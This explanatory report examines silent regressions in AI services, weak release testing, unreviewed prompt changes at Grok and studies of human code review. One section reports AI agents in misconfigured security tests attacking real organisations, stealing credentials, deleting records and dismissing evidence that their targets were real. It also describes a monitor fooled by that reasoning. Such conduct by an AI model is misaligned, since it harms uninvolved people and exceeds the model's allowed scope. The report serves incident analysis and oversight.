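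In autumn 2025, users complained about Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and OpenAI had a group of engineers investigate for a week. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found no single large cause but several smaller ones. One was a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the model to tokens that fit a required format. The bug made answers change language mid-sentence and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware also performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it. The engineers reviewed more than 100 old pull requests for the software that passes requests to the model and found only two extra newline characters, which did not affect performance.

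The investigation missed at least one fault. On 30 September, OpenAI had merged a security measure that ran whenever Codex started. As a result, programs launched by Codex could receive different environment variables (the settings a program inherits when it starts) from those in the user's own terminal. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch (2026) dates the first affected release to 1 October and says he reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than three months later. The fault produced no obvious error message and, according to Fitch, appeared only in the released version of Codex and only on certain set-ups. This account comes from the person who found the fault, and it's unclear how many users were affected.

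Other faults appear only when a service is busy. The Chinese company Zhipu handles hundreds of millions of requests a day from programming agents, according to openclaweco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*. Users of its GLM-5 models reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters. A summary on TraeAI attributes these to timing errors when busy servers stored and retrieved cached calculations. A test that sends one request at a time could run for months without triggering such an error.

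### Why release evaluations miss these faults

Developers usually compare a new version with the old one on a benchmark, but the scores vary by chance. Suppose the old version solves a share p₁ of tasks and the new one a share p₂. The number of trials needed for each version is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial is one attempt at one task, and the two versions are tested separately. The factor of 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

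For a fall from 70% to 67%, this gives about 3,750 trials per version. On a benchmark with 89 tasks, such as Terminal Bench 2.0, engineers would have to run every task 42 times with each version.

A fault that ruins only some requests is harder to detect. If it ruins 0.8% of them, a score of 70% falls by only 0.56 percentage points.

| Change | New score | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 16% of requests ruined | 58.8% | about 280 |
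| Score falls by three points | 67% | about 3,750 |
| 0.8% of requests ruined | 69.44% | about 105,000 |

The last figure assumes that every affected request fails. If the model recovers in half of these cases, the fall is only 0.28 points and the comparison requires about 420,000 trials. Anthropic says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which largely explains why its benchmarks did not detect the problem.

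Giving both versions the same tasks can make a fault easier to detect. Ideally, their answers would differ only where the fault spoils one, so every difference would be an error by the faulty version. About 1,400 tasks would then be enough to detect the 0.8% fault. However, real systems are less repeatable. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks, and the probabilities it returned kept fluctuating. One reason is that servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the rounding.

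Running more trials doesn't help if the evaluation never creates the conditions that trigger the fault. A benchmark that starts each task in a new session would miss the Claude Code bug however many trials it ran, because no session would be idle for an hour. Similarly, an evaluation that sends its questions straight to a test server would miss a routing error.

### Tests aimed at a particular fault

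A test for a specific symptom can need far fewer trials than a benchmark. An answer to an ordinary English question should contain no Thai characters, so a single one is a reason to investigate. If a fault puts them in 0.8% of answers, checking 373 answers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic has added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. But somebody has to think of the symptom first, which often happens only after an incident.

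A more general method is to compare the serving software with a slower reference program known to be correct. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) collects 90 silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models. One error in vLLM reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common sense, without any warning. In one example, the model correctly worked out that three parts of a food order cost $15, $3 and $2, but then added them as 15 + 15 + 15. It gave a total of $100, while the same model in the reference program gave $29. Developers spent months looking in the wrong places before they found the mistake in how some layers restrict their attention to nearby text.

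Two correct programs rarely produce exactly the same numbers, so a comparison has to allow for rounding. Gu and colleagues run the reference program twice, once at low precision and once at high precision, and calculate

error ratio = ‖served − precise‖ / ‖reference − precise‖

Here "served" is the output of the serving program, "reference" is the low-precision output of the reference program and "precise" is its high-precision output. If rounding alone moves the reference output by 0.010 and the served output differs by 0.012, the ratio is 1.2 and there is probably no bug. If the served output differs by 0.5, the ratio is 50. The tool calculates this ratio for each component of the model in turn and looks for the point where it rises and stays high.

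On 17 known errors, the tool identified the cause at the first attempt 80% of the time, at a cost of about $30 per error. It also found four new errors, which the developers confirmed. It needs a reliable reference program and a prompt that triggers the error, so it is better at explaining a suspected error than at discovering one that nobody has noticed. It also checks only the model's own calculations, so it would miss errors like the Claude Code bug, in which the calculations were correct but were done on the wrong text.

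### Canary releases and checks on live systems

A canary release provides many more trials than any benchmark, but its measurements are cruder. Suppose users complain about 1% of ordinary answers and 20% of ruined ones. A change that ruins 0.8% of answers would raise the complaint rate from 1% to about 1.15%. Detecting that increase takes about 72,000 requests in the canary group and as many outside it, by the formula above. A service that receives 300 million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the canary could collect the 72,000 canary requests in about 35 minutes.

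A 35-minute canary release would have missed the Claude Code bug, which affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic has since promised longer trial periods, which would give such faults time to appear.

Anthropic already used canary groups in 2025, but they did not prevent the three faults. The routing error was hard to catch this way partly because the load-balancing change of 29 August was harmless in itself and did damage only by making an older error more frequent. Such a change is also hard to test on a small share of traffic, because its effects depend on how all the traffic moves between servers.

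Anthropic therefore decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, with the same routing, chips and settings as users' requests. The table of trial numbers suggests that in 2025 such evaluations would probably have missed the routing error at 0.8%, since few companies would run 105,000 trials to look for it. About 280 trials would have been enough at 16%, so an hourly check could have raised an alarm on 31 August, before Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September.

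Ordinary monitoring counts crashes and error messages, and a fluent but worse answer produces neither. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends tracking the distribution of outputs instead, such as their length or similarity to earlier outputs. Tracking length should have clearly shown the effect of the limits on answer length in Claude Code's prompt, but it could not have shown that the shorter answers were worse.

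Zhipu built an alarm for faulty output from statistics its servers already produced during speculative sampling. In this method, a small model saves time by guessing the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. If corrupted calculations make the large model write gibberish, it should reject many more guesses than usual, and if it gets stuck repeating itself, it should accept nearly all of them. The alarm works on every request and doesn't require anyone to read users' conversations.

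Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read in 2025, especially if the user hadn't reported a problem. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

Users' reports were the first sign of trouble in most of these incidents, but they are hard to interpret. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that users were largely to blame. Outside measurements also varied. The head of the security company TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, another security company, found vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks completed by Opus 4.7, barely more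 than the 51% for the much older Opus 4.1.

InfoQ describes a more useful report by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed the logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. Laurenzo found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without studying it first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's analysis, but the symptoms fit the faults Anthropic found. The company could have calculated the same ratio of reading to editing for each new version of Claude Code.

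### The same weights from different providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can offer the same model, and comparing their services reveals faults in delivery. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models in *Model Equality Testing*. They sent each service 20 to 25 prompts, collected about ten answers to each, and counted how often two answers had the same token in the same position. If a service's answers resemble one another much more than they resemble answers from Meta's original weights, the service probably differs from the original model.

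In trials with deliberately altered models, this test typically detected the change 77% of the time. It flagged 11 of the 31 services, and each check cost less than a dollar. Some services were further from Meta's weights than a completely different model was. The test can't distinguish a bug from deliberate cost-cutting, such as storing the weights less precisely.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, found similar differences. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many poor benchmark results to users or providers choosing the wrong sampling settings, but reports that large differences between providers remained after further tests. The company published six tests, most of which target a particular kind of fault. One checks that the service enforces the correct temperature and top-p settings. Another uses long mathematics problems to expose errors in cached calculations,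 which short questions can miss. Running all six takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

One of the tests counts how often the model calls a tool. In November 2025 results from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company's own service produced 1,958 tool calls and its faster version produced 1,984. The provider Fireworks produced 1,703, about 13% fewer than the standard service. All of Fireworks' calls were correctly formed, so a test of format alone would have shown no difference. Some of these problems begin with the model's developer. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends versions of Kimi K2 with an updated chat template, the file that specifies how to lay out a conversation for the model.

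Providers can also differ in ways that affect users without changing the model's calculations. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that services for nominally identical models differed in how much text they accepted and how they reported errors. The study comes from a company that compares providers, and it did not test the quality of the answers.

Services also change over time. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 of them for more than four months. Once an hour they sent a very short prompt, asked for a single token, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely candidates. They compared the average over 24 hours with the average over the next 24. At GPT-4.1's prices, this would cost about 14 cents a year per service, compared with $332 for asking 100 algebra questions every hour. It was also slightly better than the algebra questions at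 detecting changes in trials on altered models. The monitoring flagged 37 suspected changes, including 34 in models with public weights.

The method works only when a service reveals its probabilities, as 23% of those on one large marketplace did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) removes this requirement by using prompts that leave the model almost undecided between two tokens, so that even a tiny change to the model alters which one it outputs. The paper reports tests of this approach on 131 services from 34 providers.

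Neither method would work well for finding the faults at Anthropic. With one request an hour, an error affecting 0.8% of requests would appear about once every five days and hardly change an average. The Claude Code bug did not affect the service these methods monitor. The methods are better suited to detecting changes that affect every request, such as a provider switching to less precise weights.

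Even when users detect a change, providers are often reluctant to explain it. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to share details. Users also cannot rule out that a change was deliberate. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it later admitted placing hidden limits on some uses of Claude Fable 5, which it withdrew on 10 June, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026).

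## Prompt and configuration changes that escaped checking

Changing a line in a system prompt takes a minute, and the new line can affect every answer the model gives. If a company keeps its prompts and settings outside the main code, an employee may be able to edit them on the live system without opening a pull request. Even a reviewer who sees the change has little evidence to judge it by, because a compiler can't catch mistakes in an English sentence and it is hard to predict how a model will apply it. A line that limited the length of Claude Code's answers made the product worse despite several weeks of testing.

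The evidence that companies check prompts and settings less carefully than code comes mainly from individual incidents. Three of these incidents, in 2025, involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X, so its mistakes were unusually easy to see.

### Three changes to Grok

| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change, according to xAI | An employee edited the prompt without asking anyone | Someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt | A code update brought back outdated instructions |
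| Duration | Not stated | Began at 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, end not stated | 16 hours from about 11 pm on 7 July |
| How it came to light | Users read the prompt | Users saw strange replies | xAI says it saw bad replies on the morning of 8 July |
| Response | Reverted the line and kept prompts visible | Promised published prompts, enforced review and 24-hour monitoring | Removed the old code, reorganised the system and promised to publish the new prompt |

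The February line in Grok's prompt was an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that users found it because xAI let them view the prompt. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that the employee who made the change had thought it would help, and that Musk was not involved. He added that "the system is working as it should". Users did find the line quickly, but a colleague could have caught it before release by reading that one sentence. Outsiders could see the line but had to rely on xAI's account of who wrote it and why.

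In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions that it did so when asked about a baseball player's salary and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. CNBC got similar replies in its own test, so the evidence doesn't depend on xAI or on users' screenshots.

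The cause is harder to verify. In a statement that VentureBeat reprints, xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the existing review process for prompts. The company didn't publish the added text, name the person or explain how they got around the review. Grok's replies to users attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but they aren't evidence of the cause, because a model can't observe who edits its prompt.

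In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the bot had unexpectedly added outdated instructions. One of them began "You tell it like it is", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that the old text led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. If this account is right, the incident was a programming error in which the code that assembled the prompt added old text that nobody had meant to include.

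### Checking xAI's account of July

Sixteen hours from 11 pm is 3 pm the next day in California, or early evening on the east coast, which is consistent with Storyboard18's report that Grok's X account was frozen on Tuesday evening. The speed of the repair also suggests that the fault was in the software around the model, since retraining would have taken longer. But the upstream code isn't public, so outsiders can't confirm which instructions it added or how they got there.

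xAI had also updated Grok's published prompt over the 4 July weekend. PolitiFact reports that the new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that users were already complaining of a shift to the right by the morning of 8 July. That evening, xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims from the published prompt. It later blamed the outdated instructions.

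Both changes may have contributed to Grok's extreme posts. The published change had been live for at least a day before the code update, and the most extreme posts came after the update, so the update was probably the trigger. However, the update's instruction to echo other people's posts could do more damage in a bot that also has permission to be politically incorrect. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give the same posts to four versions of Grok, with neither change, each one alone, and both. Outsiders can't do this without the complete old instructions.

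The published changes affected many of Grok's political answers. The New York Times tested Grok on political questions as the prompt changed. According to The Decoder's summary, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A short instruction can therefore shift a large share of a model's answers, but unevenly and in ways a reviewer would struggle to predict from the text. A review might not have made much difference here anyway, since xAI seems to have wanted the shift.

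### Would the promised safeguards have stopped the next incident?

Mandatory review would probably have stopped the February change. xAI had a review process by May, but it didn't stop that month's change because someone could edit the live prompt without going through it. A review requirement works only if software enforces it, for example by blocking any prompt that a second person hasn't approved. xAI promised in May to make unreviewed edits impossible, which was the right fix, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did so.

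Publishing the prompt wouldn't necessarily have prevented May's incident either, because someone who can bypass review can also leave the published copy unchanged. Publication is a reliable check only if the live system loads its prompt from the public file. Even then, readers can't see a change before it takes effect, so publication mostly shortens an incident, as it did in February.

By July, xAI had promised all three safeguards. If its account is correct, the first two didn't cover the source of the damaging text, which was old code. People reading the published prompt couldn't see that text, and a reviewer of the update might have had no reason to think it would alter Grok's instructions. The third safeguard, the monitoring team, may have helped, but it was slow. xAI says it noticed the bad replies in the morning, and the update stayed live until about 3 pm, so at least three hours passed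 before the bot went offline.

A better check would use the final prompt, exactly as the model receives it. Software could save this prompt for a few hundred sample posts before and after every update, then block the release if any difference is unexplained. The outdated instructions would have appeared as new lines, whichever program had added them.

A small test of behaviour would also help. If the May change had affected only one in ten replies to unrelated questions, asking Grok 29 ordinary questions would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. Catching July's fault would have required hostile posts in the test set, because polite questions give a bot nothing extreme to copy. Including them is a fairly obvious choice for a bot that replies to strangers on X.

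The July incident still affected Grok after the repair. A few days later, xAI explained that its new model, Grok 4, had no surname and so searched the internet when someone asked for one. Some searches found the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, the model sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) links to the change xAI published to try to fix this, which included a line telling Grok to base its responses on independent analysis. Publication was useful because outsiders could see and judge the correction.

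Reading Grok 4's prompt beforehand wouldn't have revealed either problem, since nothing in it told the model to consult Musk's opinions. The prompt did permit politically incorrect statements if they were well supported, as The Decoder points out, although xAI had removed similar wording from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts. The published text doesn't show whether xAI had decided the line was harmless or had corrected one prompt and overlooked another.

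### Security tests connected to the internet

A wrong network setting caused more direct harm in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information, called a flag. The prompt told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that built the environments, had misunderstood each other about network access.

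Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September. They involved seven runs in total.

| Model | How it came to leave the exercise | Effect on real organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It tried to reach the target through a public software registry | Harmful software ran on 15 real systems, and the model entered a security company's database |
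| Internal research model | It couldn't reach its target and looked for others | Broke into one company's application |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | Took control of an outside machine and viewed one person's data |

Much of this would have counted as good work on a sealed network, because the task was to break into machines. The wrong setting meant that the same skills were used against organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Two of the first three organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it disclosed the incidents.

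The fourth incident also involved a problem in the software around the model. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that Opus 4.6 tried to exit the task eight times after making the task impossible to complete. Every attempt failed, so it kept looking for other ways to finish. A working exit might have ended the run before it harmed anyone.

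### A single layer of defence

Anthropic concluded in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. Switching them off is reasonable only while the environment is sealed. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Each of the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a live alert would have left plenty of time to intervene.

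The prompt could have been another safeguard, but it contained the same mistake as the setting. "You do not have internet access" is a claim about the environment, and when it is false, it makes real systems look like part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks for instructions instead, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply when the network is misconfigured. The original prompts also didn't specify where the models could look for the flag, and Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have kept them off the internet.

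Anthropic already had software reviewing changes to its own infrastructure code, but that review was poorly placed to catch the fault because the faulty setting was in a partner's environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. The common supplier supports that reading of how the models got out. The split between the two companies also helps to explain why the fault lasted from at least January until Anthropic stopped its security evaluations on 23 July, since each could assume that the other had checked the network.

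### The search and the case it missed

Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It searched 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found the first three incidents. These incidents accounted for six of the runs, or about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only a 4% chance of including one. Trying one outside connection from each environment would have taken far less work and would have found the fault before anyone ran a model there.

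The search missed the January incident because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant runs overlooked a set that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while collecting material for an outside investigation by METR.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, without first deciding which runs might have been connected. The transcripts included training environments and many evaluations unrelated to security. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

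This is reassuring, but finding four known cases isn't a strong test of the scan. A method that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the scan, so an unfamiliar kind could be harder to detect. Planting incidents would give a better estimate of the scan's detection rate, and planting faults would do the same for the vetting of training environments.

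Anthropic separately reviewed recent evaluations in its own sandboxes. It found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to harm outside the sandbox. Misconfigurations therefore seem considerably more common than serious incidents, which is a good reason to look for them directly.

### Checking isolation before each run

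Anthropic stopped external security evaluations of unreleased models while it drew up new practices, and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to them. By default, the test environment's only outside connection should be to the model's own service. Someone must verify this before every evaluation, because a previously sealed network may no longer be sealed.

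Partners should also have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. It should stop and report if it succeeds. Ideally, all this happens inside a second sandbox, so that a successful escape leads only to another closed environment. Partners must also check that the task has a solution, since a model that can't reach its intended target may look for another one, as happened in at least three of the four incidents.

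During the run, a monitor with a description of the permitted targets should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes beyond those targets, the monitor should end the exercise and alert a person. Anthropic has built a similar classifier for its own tests that blocks actions before they take effect.

Engineers have to run the connection test from the machines the model will use, since a test from a neighbouring machine may pass while the model's own machine is connected. A broken test can also report that nothing is reachable. To rule this out, engineers could run the test once on a machine they have deliberately connected and make sure that it fails.

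Monitors need similar tests. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor it uses to review completed work. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. Bercovich and colleagues found the opposite for reward hacking, where access to the reasoning nearly doubled the detection rate. Anthropic's newer live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the company built them after the incidents with that behaviour in mind.

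### How far the models were to blame

In July, Anthropic initially judged the incidents to be closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The models had often written that their surroundings were simulated, and the company accepted that they believed this. In September, it said that it should have avoided such strong claims about the models' beliefs. It still called the configuration error the proximate cause and thought that the incidents wouldn't have happened on an isolated network. But it now also blamed two faults in the models. One was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The other was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

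The revision rests partly on resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a point in the transcript after editing what it can see. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same computer outputs one at a time, without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests that the evidence was clear enough and that the model's own reasoning had led it to dismiss that evidence.

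The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a better prompt might well have prevented that incident. The internal research model stopped by itself once it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most of the replays, so its stopping in the actual run may have been luck.

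Anthropic suggests that one possible cause of the biased reasoning is that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation when unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulations. This assumption would usually be right in training, but it could do real damage when someone leaves a test connected to live systems.

A separate incident suggests that the network setting was not solely to blame. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a security test, and the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the model often continued even after the institute told it that its targets were real people unrelated to the test. The choice of model made a large difference, since in replays from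 one point in the transcript Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models under similar conditions.

Still, the two kinds of fault need different fixes, and the network setting is much easier to fix than the model's behaviour. Anthropic's newer models still behave badly in some simulated versions of these tests, but an isolated network protects outsiders from a reckless model regardless of why it acts that way.

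Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in who gets blamed. In September it signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR would have access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who could share confidential information. The first eight weeks would have ended in early November, but the agreement allows for an extension, and METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December.

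METR has published two related reviews, but neither fills the gap. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data but covered a different subject. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says a proper investigation should establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances.

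## What human code review catches and misses

The change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed code review, but the Claude Code bug that deleted the model's reasoning had passed several reviews. Incidents like these can't show how often review fails, because faults caught in review rarely become public. Researchers have therefore planted faults in code and counted how many of them reviewers find. They have also compared the review records of large projects with the defects found after release.

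### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Formal code review dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan described a procedure called inspection. Reviewers studied the code, often with a checklist, and then met the author in person to discuss it. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues write in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014) that Fagan's small teams found fewer errors in later testing, presumably because inspection had already removed some.

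Much of the early evidence is hard to apply today. Basili and Selby's 1987 experiment, which compared code reading with testing, included only 34 defects. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) consider this too few to show which kinds of defects reviewers tend to find. They also repeat an estimate that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects, but today's reviews are much less thorough than Fagan's.

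*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) describes code review for Google's Chrome browser, a good example of the modern process. The author uploads a change and invites reviewers, who either ask for improvements or reply "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Each revision starts another round. Chrome requires a review for every change, and its practices mirror those inside Google. Nobody has to hold a meeting or set aside time to prepare, which makes review quick enough to use on thousands of small changes but also lets a reviewer approve a change after a glance.

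### What reviewers comment on

Most defects that reviewers find make code harder to understand or change, as a confusing name or a duplicated passage would, but don't affect what the program visibly does. Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from nine industrial reviews and 23 reviews of students' code, and found that about 75% were of this kind. They counted as a defect anything the review team agreed was a deviation from quality.

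Other data give a similar ratio. In an earlier analysis of 130 inspection sessions, which Mäntylä and Lassenius summarise, 18% of the findings were functional faults, which would make the software fail, 60% concerned maintainability and 22% were false alarms. Excluding false alarms, functional faults made up 23%. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports roughly the same split for more than 1,400 changes made during review in two projects.

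The ratio of functional faults found to style comments describes what reviewers comment on, so it doesn't show that they miss most functional faults. Suppose a change contains 20 functional faults. Reviewers who find 15 and make 45 style comments have the same ratio as reviewers who find 5 and make 15 style comments, but the first group caught 75% of the faults and the second only 25%. To calculate the detection rate, someone has to know how many faults there were.

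Comments on maintainability can also prevent later errors. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment in which fixing errors took 36% longer in the worse structured of two programs that did the same thing. Anthropic partly blamed messy code for the faults in its training environments, and a reviewer could have objected to the messy code before it caused any faults.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird studied teams at Microsoft through observation, interviews, surveys and hundreds of review comments. People said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected. Reviewers also shared knowledge and suggested other solutions. Reviewers can comment on names and layout without understanding a change, but Bacchelli and Bird concluded that understanding the code and the change is the central difficulty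 of review, and that existing tools gave little help with it.

### Experiments with planted faults

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java code that managed employees' holidays. The instructions didn't mention security. The code each participant reviewed contained an ordinary bug in how it handled an unusual case, and one of two security faults.

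For 80 participants, the security fault was an SQL injection. The program pasted the user's text straight into a database command, so a user could change what the command did. The other 66 had code that failed to check a number, which let users gain something by entering a negative value. This is similar to the arithmetic tutor's problem with minus signs, since both authors forgot about negative numbers.

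Both security faults arise because the program trusts what the user enters, but 65% of the reviewers found the injection and only 21% found the unchecked number. Braz and colleagues describe the injection as seven times more likely to be found, which is a ratio of odds. In percentage terms, reviewers were about three times as likely to find it.

Recognition probably explains the difference. SQL injection appears in textbooks and even in jokes, and reviewers who found it often said it was common and easy to notice. To find the unchecked number, reviewers had to imagine what a user might enter. Many faults in AI software are more like the unchecked number. For example, a reviewer is unlikely to have memorised a pattern for a harness that clears the reasoning on every turn instead of once.

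Only 52% of the participants found the ordinary bug, although Google's guidelines specifically encourage reviewers to check for that type.

The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. On the second look, 13 of 28 found the injection and 7 of 52 found the unchecked number. Many could therefore recognise the injection but hadn't been looking for security problems at first. Sixty people still missed the vulnerability, and some of them had mistaken the ordinary bug for it.

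*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of instructions more directly. In the study, 150 participants reviewed a 160-line change for registering users on a website. The code had two security faults. It wrote sensitive data, including details of the user's password, to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups and told only some groups that the review was about security.

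| Planted fault | Found without a security prompt | Found with one |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Sensitive data in a log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Use of MD5 | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

In the first two rows, the same people looked twice, so some of the improvement could come from the extra time. The last two rows compare separate groups who each looked once, so they are better evidence that the instruction itself helped. The 3% is very rough because it represents one person, who worked at a bank that sends staff warnings about this problem.

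These results are encouraging because telling reviewers what to look for takes almost no effort. However, it might make them less likely to notice other problems. In the 2021 experiment, nobody who had missed the ordinary bug reported it on the second reading, though they may have ignored it because they had been asked about security. The 2022 code had no ordinary bug, so this effect could not be measured there.

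Differences between both experiments and normal work probably affected the results. The participants were volunteers who didn't know the code and had no stake in whether it worked. A colleague on the same project would know more about what the code was supposed to do, but might be in more of a hurry or trust the author too much. Paying reviewers doesn't seem to stop them from missing errors either. When researchers hired 30 developers to search a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none found all seven. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. False reports take time to check and can lead people to dismiss real ones, as happened with some of Anthropic's faulty training environments.

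### Checklists, reading speed and experience

Some participants in the 2022 experiment also received a security checklist. One group had 22 questions, including one for each planted fault, and another had a shorter list of seven that applied directly to the code. In both groups, 46% found the logging fault, the same share as with the simple instruction alone. For MD5, the shares were 57% with the long list, 68% with the short one and 61% without a list.

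Braz and colleagues conclude that the checklists made no significant difference. But with about 40 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 30 percentage points, so the checklists could have had a smaller but useful effect. Research on formal inspections is mixed. In one experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, students with checklists found more issues and raised half as many false alarms, while several other experiments found no clear benefit.

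A checklist may be more useful when it raises questions that reviewers would never think to ask. Someone who knows that MD5 is insecure only needs a reason to look for it, but an engineer new to reinforcement learning may not know that a grader shouldn't receive the model's reasoning. None of the experiments tested a checklist of problems unfamiliar to the reviewers.

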